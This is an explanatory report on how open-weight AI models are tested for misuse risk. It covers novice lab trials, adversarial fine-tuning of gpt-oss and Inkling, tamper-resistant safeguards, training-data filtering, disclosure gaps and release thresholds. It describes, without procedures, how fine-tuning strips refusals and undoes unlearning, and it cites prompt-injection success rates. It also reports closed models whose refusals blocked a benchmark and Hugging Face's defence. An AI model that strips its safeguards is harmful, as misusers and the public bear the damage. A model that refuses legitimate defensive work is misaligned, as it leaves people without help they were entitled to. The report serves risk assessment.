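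Old transcripts can make testing faster. Researchers can give each new model the questions that real novices asked in earlier trials and have experts check the answers, which takes far less time than eight weeks in a laboratory. Better advice at the points where earlier participants got stuck is a good reason to run a new trial. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

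### Can enough tests show that a model is safe?

In February 2026, David Krueger told Canadian legislators that tests can show danger but not safety. He also said that we should not expect "any amount of investment" to change this in the foreseeable future. That same month, Anthropic reported that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

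Once models pass the easy tests, developers can no longer point to failures on them and have to rely on trials with people, which are slower and much less precise. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the 31% reference for experts.

Krueger is right that tests cannot establish absolute safety, because no finite set of tests covers everything people might do with a model. But his claim understates how hard it is to show that a model is dangerous. As the laboratory trial demonstrates, a high score on the VCT does not show that a model is dangerous in a novice's hands. Judging either safety or danger depends on evidence about the steps that a test leaves out.

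Several tests can still provide much stronger evidence than one if they have different weaknesses. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model gives novices serious help, and that a trial would detect such help 73% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the trial finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. A second, independent trial of the same quality that also finds nothing would reduce it to about 2%. But if both trials would miss the help for the same reason, such as participants not knowing how to use the model, the chance stays near 7% after the second.

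The evidence on biology is not yet this consistent. Benchmarks consistently show that models have a great deal of expert knowledge, and the study by Zhang and colleagues shows that novices can use some of it on a computer. The trial of attack plans found the weakest effect in biology, but it relied on experts' estimates of what would work. The laboratory trial tested what people could actually do, but with models from mid-2025. None of these trials ran the most important test, which is to give novices a 2026 model in a laboratory.

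Developers have better evidence for a more modest claim, that a new model is no more capable than one people can already download. If they give two models the same test under the same conditions, a badly worded question or a tight limit on output will often affect both. Reflection relies on this kind of comparison when it rates Beam's added biological risk as limited. Beam ranked eleventh of 13 models on both of the longer DNA tasks, which supports the rating, but it tied for third on the VCT and narrowly came first on the pathogen test. The results make it plausible that Beam adds little to what GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already offer, but they don't establish that any of the three is safe.

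## How is a model tested when anyone can modify it?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model, so a developer that plans to publish the weights has to test versions other than the one it will release. Testers can do this through adversarial fine-tuning, in which they modify the model as a misuser would and measure what the modified version can do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025, and the US company Thinking Machines did something similar for its model Inkling in 2026.

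### The published version sets only a minimum

The published version of gpt-oss scores about zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refuses to answer them. Before the model's release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues modified it through further training, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The modified model answered the questions and scored above their estimate for human experts.

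Because anyone can modify the model, a test of the published version gives only a lower bound on what it can do once modified. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger, so the lower bound becomes less informative.

The developer has to assess the range of versions that other people could make from the model. A company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. It can also make the model more useful to people who want to misuse it by improving its general skill in biology or computer security. Other people make models riskier on purpose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable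 safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A simulated attack on the weights gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because it shows what one team achieved, and a better-funded or more inventive team might achieve more. Tse and colleagues describe such attacks as a way to get "tighter upper bounds", which is a slight overstatement. Still, a simulated attack usually gives a much more useful lower bound than the score of the published model.

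### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then made one version specialised in biology and another in hacking.

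For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist material, some of it private to OpenAI. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra training data for that skill. They then compared the trained model with human experts and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

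| Biology test | Expert level used for comparison | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
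| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Clearly better |

The main closed baseline was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged it to be below "High", the level at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger protections. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the tacit knowledge questions and below it on the other three tests. SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

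The hacking version improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set of professional-level exercises, its gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills.

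Extra attempts would have helped somewhat, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results supported the release. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the modified version.

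Both conclusions were reasonable in the summer of 2025. The hacking result in particular is now dated, because GLM-5.2 has got a long way through simulated networks much harder than any gpt-oss could manage.

### What the gpt-oss study left out

Wallace and colleagues compared a modified gpt-oss with unmodified rivals. The rivals would probably have improved with training too, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous than it would in an equal comparison. In this respect, the finding that gpt-oss added little is stronger than it first appears.

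The choice of o3 as the baseline has the opposite effect. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent a misuser who gets around every safeguard on the hosted service. If those safeguards worked even moderately well, real misusers were getting less help from o3 than this baseline implies, and open weights would have added more than the comparison suggests.

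The set of open models also changed while OpenAI was testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with it. If OpenAI had finished before those releases, the same model would have looked like a larger advance. Özcan and colleagues objected to using a baseline that changes like this, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could take open models past the High level.

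The simulated attacker had limits as well. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated a real one:

- Their training data was small and left out some skills. It contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- They gave the model fairly simple tools, although earlier research had obtained better results with more elaborate ones.
- They did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

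They also left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's policy tracks, because they thought the model was far from the High level and that further training would not change this.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some changes were substantial. For instance, the researchers added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from protocols that nobody had put online, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

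METR (2025) published its own account of the review. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if someone had more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and before publication OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the final one.

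METR's most serious remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, which it did not share. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the models reached expert level on the tacit knowledge questions. Every model that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the 80% that the experts' most common answers would earn. Whether that counts as expert level depends on which of the two numbers OpenAI chose.

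### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for signs of deception and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model responds to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide.

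The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran these versions through its weapons and hacking tests. It reports that they offered no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models. The outside testers also found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk already posed by such models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

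That conclusion is plausible, because Inkling is not among the strongest open models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives it 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work through typed commands, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. But the published evidence is thin, because neither document gives scores for the modified versions or the size of the simulated attacker's budget. The model card does report safety scores for the published version, including 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model resists harmful requests. These scores measure the safeguard a downloader can remove most easily. The software developer Simon Willison remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US AI companies.

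Thinking Machines describes its experiment as a search for worst-case capabilities, but it reports training the models only to comply with requests. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. This extra training may have mattered less than it sounds, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. Still, Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service and offers Inkling for customers to adapt, so a test of what a skilled customer could achieve with specialised training would have been especially relevant.

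### When the simulated attacker is too weak

Some researchers try to make safeguards that survive modification. A model is more tamper-resistant the more effort an attacker needs to remove its safeguards or restore an ability that the developer took out. One approach is "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Another is to simulate attacks during training so that the safeguards adapt to them.

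These methods have mostly disappointed. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other people attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods, which had made the knowledge hard to reach but left it in the weights.

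Part of the difference between "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" may come from the units. A step is one update of the weights and usually uses several examples. At 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples take 625 steps.

The main difficulty is simulating the attacker. Someone who fine-tunes a model chooses the training data, the size of each update, the number of updates and the training method, and a defence that holds under one combination may fail under another. Suppose each combination has a 10% chance of breaking a safeguard. A tester who tries one has a 90% chance of finding that the safeguard holds. An attacker needs only one success, and trying twenty combinations gives an 88% chance of it if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The attacker can also see immediately when the model stops refusing.

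People who design a defence are poorly suited to test it, because they tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. A fair test needs a separate team that knows how the defence works and has a reason to break it. The team should also check that the model is still competent after an attack. If an attack removes the refusals but leaves a model that writes nonsense, the safeguard has in a sense worked. The team should check the defended model's competence before any attack too, since methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

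Even an accurate count of steps can make a safeguard sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker OpenAI imagined, who has $1 million, could run a $50 attack 20,000 times. Results would be easier to interpret if testers stated the money, time and skill an attack required.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

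A developer can also keep a model from learning hazardous information by removing documents that contain it before training. An attacker who removes the model's refusals can then get little such information from it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by O'Brien and colleagues that filtered texts related to biological threats out of training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, several times more than models protected by the best methods applied after training. Tse and colleagues report that such filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Five people, including Casper and O'Brien, worked on both the study and the later review, so results from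 other groups matter, and OpenAI's were less encouraging.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology-related datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After removing refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

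Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering failed, but it is a rather weak test because the main known difference between the two models is the halving. If a developer removes half of all documents at random, a fact that appeared in a hundred of them will still appear in about fifty. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove nearly everything on a narrow subject. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that thoroughness matters more than the volume of text removed.

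Filtering training data, however thoroughly, also cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A misuser can supply such documents or connect the model to a search engine. It is unclear how much the missing knowledge still matters then. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers online in their own field, so a model without that knowledge may search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models. A well-funded attacker could also collect the missing documents and train the model on them.

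It is hard to say what a developer should remove from the training data to keep a model from learning to hack. Programmers have to understand how someone could exploit a flaw in order to fix it, and much the same texts teach both. Thinking Machines suggests that filtering may work better for biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents, but it concedes that a capable model might work out some of what is missing. The gpt-oss results fit this contrast. The model failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general, and a developer would want to keep the abilities those tasks require, such as managing time and using tools.

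Developers also have to filter early, because if they discover at the end of training that the filter missed something, they may have to retrain the model from the beginning. Material in other languages is easy to miss, and nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, will need stricter filters.

### What researchers still cannot measure

Casper and colleagues list unsolved problems in testing modified models. The first is that researchers lack a common method. They measure the size of an attack in steps, examples, computing power or effort, and the two existing toolkits for running such tests cover only some of the ways to modify a model. Two developers can therefore both report that their safeguards survived tampering even though they tested quite different things.

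Researchers also do not know which modifications produce the worst case. Nearly all research concerns fine-tuning, but people can also merge models, prune or quantise them, edit particular weights, steer the calculations inside a running model, or train a second model to imitate the first. Some of these changes are known to weaken safety, but researchers have not systematically tested them against defences designed to resist tampering.

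Testing every possible modification would be impossible. With eight kinds of modification and ten settings for each, a team would need 80 runs to try them one at a time and 2,800 to try every pair (28 pairs × 100 combinations of settings). Researchers would have to learn which attacks are redundant so that they could test a short list instead. Until they do, a developer can only say which attacks it tried and why it expected those to be the strongest.

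After releasing a model, developers cannot easily check whether their simulated attacker resembled the real ones. Sites such as Hugging Face host many thousands of modified models, and testing even a fraction of them with further fine-tuning would be expensive. If developers could compare their own modified version with the most capable ones users later published, they would learn whether they had been too optimistic and could correct the next test.

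### What a standard would have to fix

Because of these gaps, a standard cannot guarantee that a test finds the worst case. The standard can still make tests comparable by specifying the simulated attacker's resources and effort.

The simulated attacker's budget should match that of the best-funded group likely to share its modified version, because everyone else can then use the result. The budget should cover staff time, skill and computing. It should also allow for training getting cheaper, since people can keep using published weights for years. If the price of a given amount of training halved every year, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost $125,000 in three years. OpenAI's reviewers asked about attack costs, and the company left estimates of future costs for later.

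Testers should state what data the simulated attacker can train on, and in particular whether it includes the documents the developer filtered out. They also need to keep the final test questions out of the training data. Wallace and colleagues trained their hacking model on the easier exercises, so they could use only its scores on the professional ones as evidence.

Access to a browser made a large difference in biology tests and almost none in hacking tests, where the gpt-oss model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. A standard should therefore require the tools a misuser would plausibly have for the task, and the same tools for every model in the comparison. Where this is impractical, the developer should say which model the difference favours, as Wallace and colleagues did.

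Testers need to report how many times the modified model could try each task and how many ways of modifying the model they tried before settling on the best. The second number is easier to forget, but it matters because a team that tried only one method has learned little about the others.

A developer that hopes to publish a model's weights has a reason to stop testing as soon as the results look reassuring. If a modified version crosses the danger level, the team can stop, because one success shows that the weights allow it. If it stays below that level, the team should continue until it has spent the agreed budget or until a set number of new methods in a row have brought no meaningful gain. OpenAI's hacking study came close to meeting the condition on new methods. After the main training, the researchers tried three other approaches and none added more than four percentage points, but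 nobody had said beforehand how many approaches would be enough.

A simulated attack on this scale would be too expensive for a university group or a small company. They can start more cheaply by removing the model's refusals, giving it suitable tools and running the standard tests. If the model scores far below existing open models, there is little reason to spend $1 million on specialised training. If it scores near the danger level, the developer should pay for the full test or withhold the weights until someone else can run it.

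Developers can keep the details of the attack private and still have outsiders review them. OpenAI described its training only in outline and did not release the modified weights, but it gave its reviewers a detailed description of the training data and tasks in confidence. Changing the model after the test can make the result obsolete. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the training method or the model's tools. OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and judged its abilities similar to those of the final one. A standard should ask developers to support such a judgement by repeating a few tests on the weights they publish.

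## How much testing do developers report before publishing weights?

Most developers that publish weights report little about what a modified version of their model could do. OpenAI described its simulated attack on gpt-oss in detail. Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment on Inkling but published only its conclusions. Worst-case tests of this kind are "currently uncommon in practice", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety.

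### One family out of 37

The broadest count comes from RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026). Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks particular to open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models. They also review the 37 families of models that developers released from 2025 through April 2026, where a family is a group of related models, such as the two sizes of gpt-oss. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

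Reviewers outside a company can usually count only what the company has disclosed, so they can't distinguish a developer that tested thoroughly and kept the results private from one that ran no tests. They can also overrate a developer that describes a test well but carries it out badly. The count is therefore good evidence that the public has little information about testing, but weaker evidence about how carefully developers test.

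It also treats every family alike, although some models need much less testing than others. Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to a model's ability relative to the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get only a simplified evaluation. The finding that 19 or more families met none of the four approaches is less worrying if most of them were weak models, and more worrying if they included the strongest open models of early 2026.

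The RAND review stops in April 2026, before Thinking Machines released Inkling and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so practice may have improved since. The agreement among researchers is also not fully independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of both the review and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and the Singapore Consensus cites both when it calls worst-case testing uncommon.

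Developers could justify testing only the published version if its safeguards were hard to remove. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 family or xAI's older Grok 1. For models like these, a high refusal rate measures protection that anyone who downloads the weights can remove by fine-tuning.

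### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

The AI safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. It found the model only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

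Claude's refusals left the benchmark unfinished, so the comparison with Claude is incomplete. It shows how well Claude's safeguards worked on those requests, but not what Claude could do without them. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is therefore probably the better guide to how far GLM-5.2 lags in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag behind closed models in general at four to seven months, which fits SaferAI's result.

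A developer that relies on trained refusals has to check whether they survive modification, but GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, so an ordinary user could get the same answers as someone who knew how to retrain it. Testing the published version therefore comes closer to the worst case than it did for gpt-oss, which refused dangerous biology questions. Specialised training could still make GLM-5.2 more dangerous than SaferAI's results suggest.

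Test results can depend on whether testers use a hosted service or download the model. Filters on a hosted service add to the model's trained refusals, so a refusal rate measured there can make the downloaded model look safer than it is, unless the rate is zero.

Refusals can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack, leading closed models refused to help because of their safeguards, and it then used Z.ai's GLM to defend itself, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. A developer could reasonably decide that its model should help with security work that looks suspicious out of context. That decision is harder to defend in biology, because few people face an emergency that requires a chatbot's help with a dangerous virus. In either field, a developer that chose to allow such requests could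 say so in its release documents, so that readers would know it was not an oversight.

SaferAI's work also shows that outsiders can supply some of the evidence a developer leaves out. The AI safety company Gray Swan does this too, with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, and the tracker is meant to bring independent results together. One of its tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

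Those numbers are relevant to a different question from SaferAI's. An honest company can use them to judge whether strangers could hijack its software, but they provide little evidence of what a criminal could do with Nemotron on purpose. More important, outsiders often get a model only when everyone else does. If they find something alarming, they can warn defenders and influence the next release, but the weights are already public.

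### Apertus 1.5 and GLM-5.3

The public institutions behind Apertus 1.5 disclose far more about how they made their models than most companies do. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, from a project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The project publishes the weights, training code and recipes, evaluation software, and a list of the training datasets for anyone to download.

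Before release, the team also evaluated the models by hand in nine areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- dual use and insurgency
- information operations, such as organised propaganda
- sexual abuse, including of children
- offensive cybersecurity
- prompt injection through images or sound as well as text
- harmful disinformation
- harmful health advice
- defamation of private people

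This list is much broader than the two or three catastrophic risks that most companies' safety policies focus on. It includes common abuses with a single victim, which a test focused on weapons would miss. The write-up of all nine fills about three pages of a report of more than 130, so it is closer to a summary than a full record. That may be proportionate for models of this size. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones.

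The project also publishes versions of the models from earlier stages of training. These include the base models, which have learned from text, images and sound but have not yet had the later training that shapes how they respond. Someone who dislikes the finished model's behaviour can start from one of these instead of undoing the later training. The earlier versions are very useful to researchers, who can see how a behaviour appears from one stage to the next. But testing the finished model doesn't cover them, and a developer that publishes several versions should assess the most dangerous one.

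Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus, and the project uses the same step to send them updates. Developers of open-weight models often do not know whom to tell when they find a flaw, and this partly solves that problem. It does not help with people who get a copy elsewhere, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone pass the models on.

As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tried the model. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, add that the partners worked in controlled settings and that wider access, including through an API, came next. The company published the weights only "once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete".

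The description says who got access and in what order, but not what the partners found or what test result would have kept the weights private. Outsiders can see that Z.ai was more careful than a company that publishes everything on the first day, but they can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision to publish.

The length of the delay also limits what the tests could have covered. In two weeks, security specialists can try a model on known flaws and some defenders can start fixing what it finds, but there is far too little time for a trial like the one in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

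Developers may have other reasons to wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights, so a gap does not prove that they are testing it. RedMonk finds that these gaps are getting longer overall and that the reasons are shifting from safety reviews to business decisions, as @IT reports. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. A company may wait so that it can sell access to the hosted version first. If it waits for safety reasons, it can let others check this by publishing what it tested in the meantime.

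Peer review takes even longer. Tse and colleagues list it among the best practices for documenting an open-weight release, and refer to the DeepSeek-R1 paper in *Nature*. That paper came out in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek published the model's weights in January. Independent referees can improve the record and make later models safer, but on that timetable they cannot inform the release.

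### What a usable report contains

A report on misuse tests is useful if it discloses enough for a reader to dispute its conclusion. In STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues make this possible by asking for the threat model, the results that would rule an ability in or out, and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion.

By that standard, OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss describe the threat model well but do not fully report the deciding results, because the company kept its biology thresholds private. Thinking Machines' documents on Inkling are even weaker because they give no scores for the modified versions.

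Reports on open-weight models also need to state which version each score describes. Tse and colleagues want model documentation to disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. People who download the weights do not have to run that monitoring, so the developer should also report results with it switched off.

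The report should also give scores for a modified version of the model, the simulated attacker's budget, and existing models' scores on the same tests. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, and they note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Z.ai helped write the recommendation on worst-case tests, so it is fair to judge the company's next release by it.

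A model can also inherit weaknesses from other models used in its training. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a practice called distillation, or use another model to grade its answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes a standard safety card that lists the models and machine-written data that influenced a model, along with the results of safety tests. Its motto, "heritage over capability", goes too far for misuse, where what a model can do matters more than where it learned to do it. But the card would help people who build on a model find out which models' flaws they might be inheriting. This is difficult now because information gets lost as people copy and alter models. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the original developer's restrictions on use often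 disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

A report that mentions outside reviewers should explain what they were asked to do, because readers might otherwise mistake their involvement for approval of the release. METR, for example, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, not the decision to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's model card, the company adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with the six most urgent ones.

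### Why developers stay silent

The burden of testing is the most obvious reason for a developer to report nothing. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary of the article on proportionality by Mougan and colleagues, names three burdens that a required test can impose: computing, development work, and disruption to a company's infrastructure or to the release itself. These burdens may be heavier for developers of open-weight models. RedMonk points out that many of them have no clear way to recoup the cost of a model they give away, and that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are in a harder position than companies that already have a profitable business.

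A developer can reasonably skip a million-dollar simulated attack because of its cost, but cost hardly justifies skipping the cheaper step of removing a model's refusals and repeating the standard misuse tests. It also doesn't justify not reporting tests the company has already run.

Some findings are also hazardous to publish, which is a reason to withhold a test's details but rarely its overall result. If announcing the result would attract criminals to the model, the developer has a strong reason not to publish the weights.

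Competition affects what developers disclose as well as how long they test. A company that reports a worrying result may face criticism, new regulation or a lawsuit that a rival avoids by reporting nothing. Hacking results are a partial exception, because a high score can also attract customers. Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score in its model card, and it was more than double GLM-5.2's. A similar jump in a model's ability to help with biological weapons would attract few customers, so competition alone is unlikely to lead developers to disclose it.

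Developers may be running tests and publishing mainly the reassuring results. Suppose that 100 developers each release a model, and 40 of them test a modified version. Thirty get reassuring results and 27 of them publish, while ten get alarming results and only two publish. Readers would see 29 reports, 93% of them reassuring, although a quarter of the tests had alarming results. Of the 71 developers who published nothing, 60 would have run no test, three would have withheld reassuring results, and eight would have withheld alarming ones.

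Nobody knows the real figures, but a developer could remove much of the doubt by publishing one page that lists every misuse test it ran on the model, including those it stopped early, and gives a reason for each result it withholds. In the example, readers would learn that 11 developers had unshared results, and could ask them to show those results to an independent reviewer. The page would reveal nothing hazardous and take almost no effort to write. A developer could still lie on it, but it is easier to punish a developer for a false statement than for saying nothing.

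## How can test results become a release decision?

A developer's misuse tests might show that a modified version of its model solves 55 of 100 hacking tasks. To decide whether to publish the weights, the developer still has to estimate how often misusers would succeed with the model and how much damage they would do. It then has to allow for safeguards and compare the remaining risk with a limit.

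### From a score to a channel

Suppose 200 criminal groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and each successful attack costs its victims $5 million. The developer could then reason as follows:

1. Capability: the modified model can carry out several steps of the attack that most of these groups find hard.
2. Likelihood: 2% of the groups succeed with existing tools, and 5% would succeed with the new model, which adds six successful attacks a year.
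3. Severity: six more attacks would cost victims $30 million.
4. Residual risk: on a hosted service, filters and account bans would stop 80% of the additional attacks, leaving $6 million. With public weights, the whole $30 million remains.
5. Threshold: the developer has decided in advance to accept at most $20 million of added damage a year.
6. Channel: the developer can host the model but should not publish its weights.

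The weakest step is inferring likelihood from capability, because no formula converts 55 solved tasks into a 5% success rate for criminals. If the true rate were 3.5%, the release would add three attacks and $15 million of damage, and the developer could publish. That difference of 1.5 percentage points reverses the decision, but it is far too small for current tests to detect.

The estimate of residual risk is also less certain when weights are public, because it depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives modification. Tse and colleagues want developers to report this greater uncertainty along with the estimate.

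Developers can set a limit on capability or compare the model with others instead of estimating attacks and damage. This leaves part of the reasoning unstated, since a capability limit makes sense only if someone has judged what misusers would do with a model that exceeds it.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold stays the same whatever other developers release. OpenAI's High level for biology is one example, because a model can reach it even if ten others already have. Meta's safety policy has another, which measures dangerous hacking ability by a task that would take a team of human experts a month or more.

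A relative threshold depends on what other developers have released. A template for safety policies from METR (2025) uses one to decide how well a company must protect unreleased weights from theft. One group of security measures applies only if no open-weight model on the market is better than the company's model, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download.

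Relative thresholds are easier to apply, because testers can run two models on the same tasks without estimating how many attacks either would cause. They also come closer to measuring the risk a release adds. But if the baseline rises with every release, a series of models can each pass while their small increases in risk add up. Absolute thresholds, on the other hand, can block a model that adds little risk.

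### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, which had been one of the less forthcoming open-weight developers, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models.

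| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, reduces the risks and considers a staged release, and its ethics committee approves |
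| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The analysis confirms a documented margin of safety below the red lines, and the committee approves |

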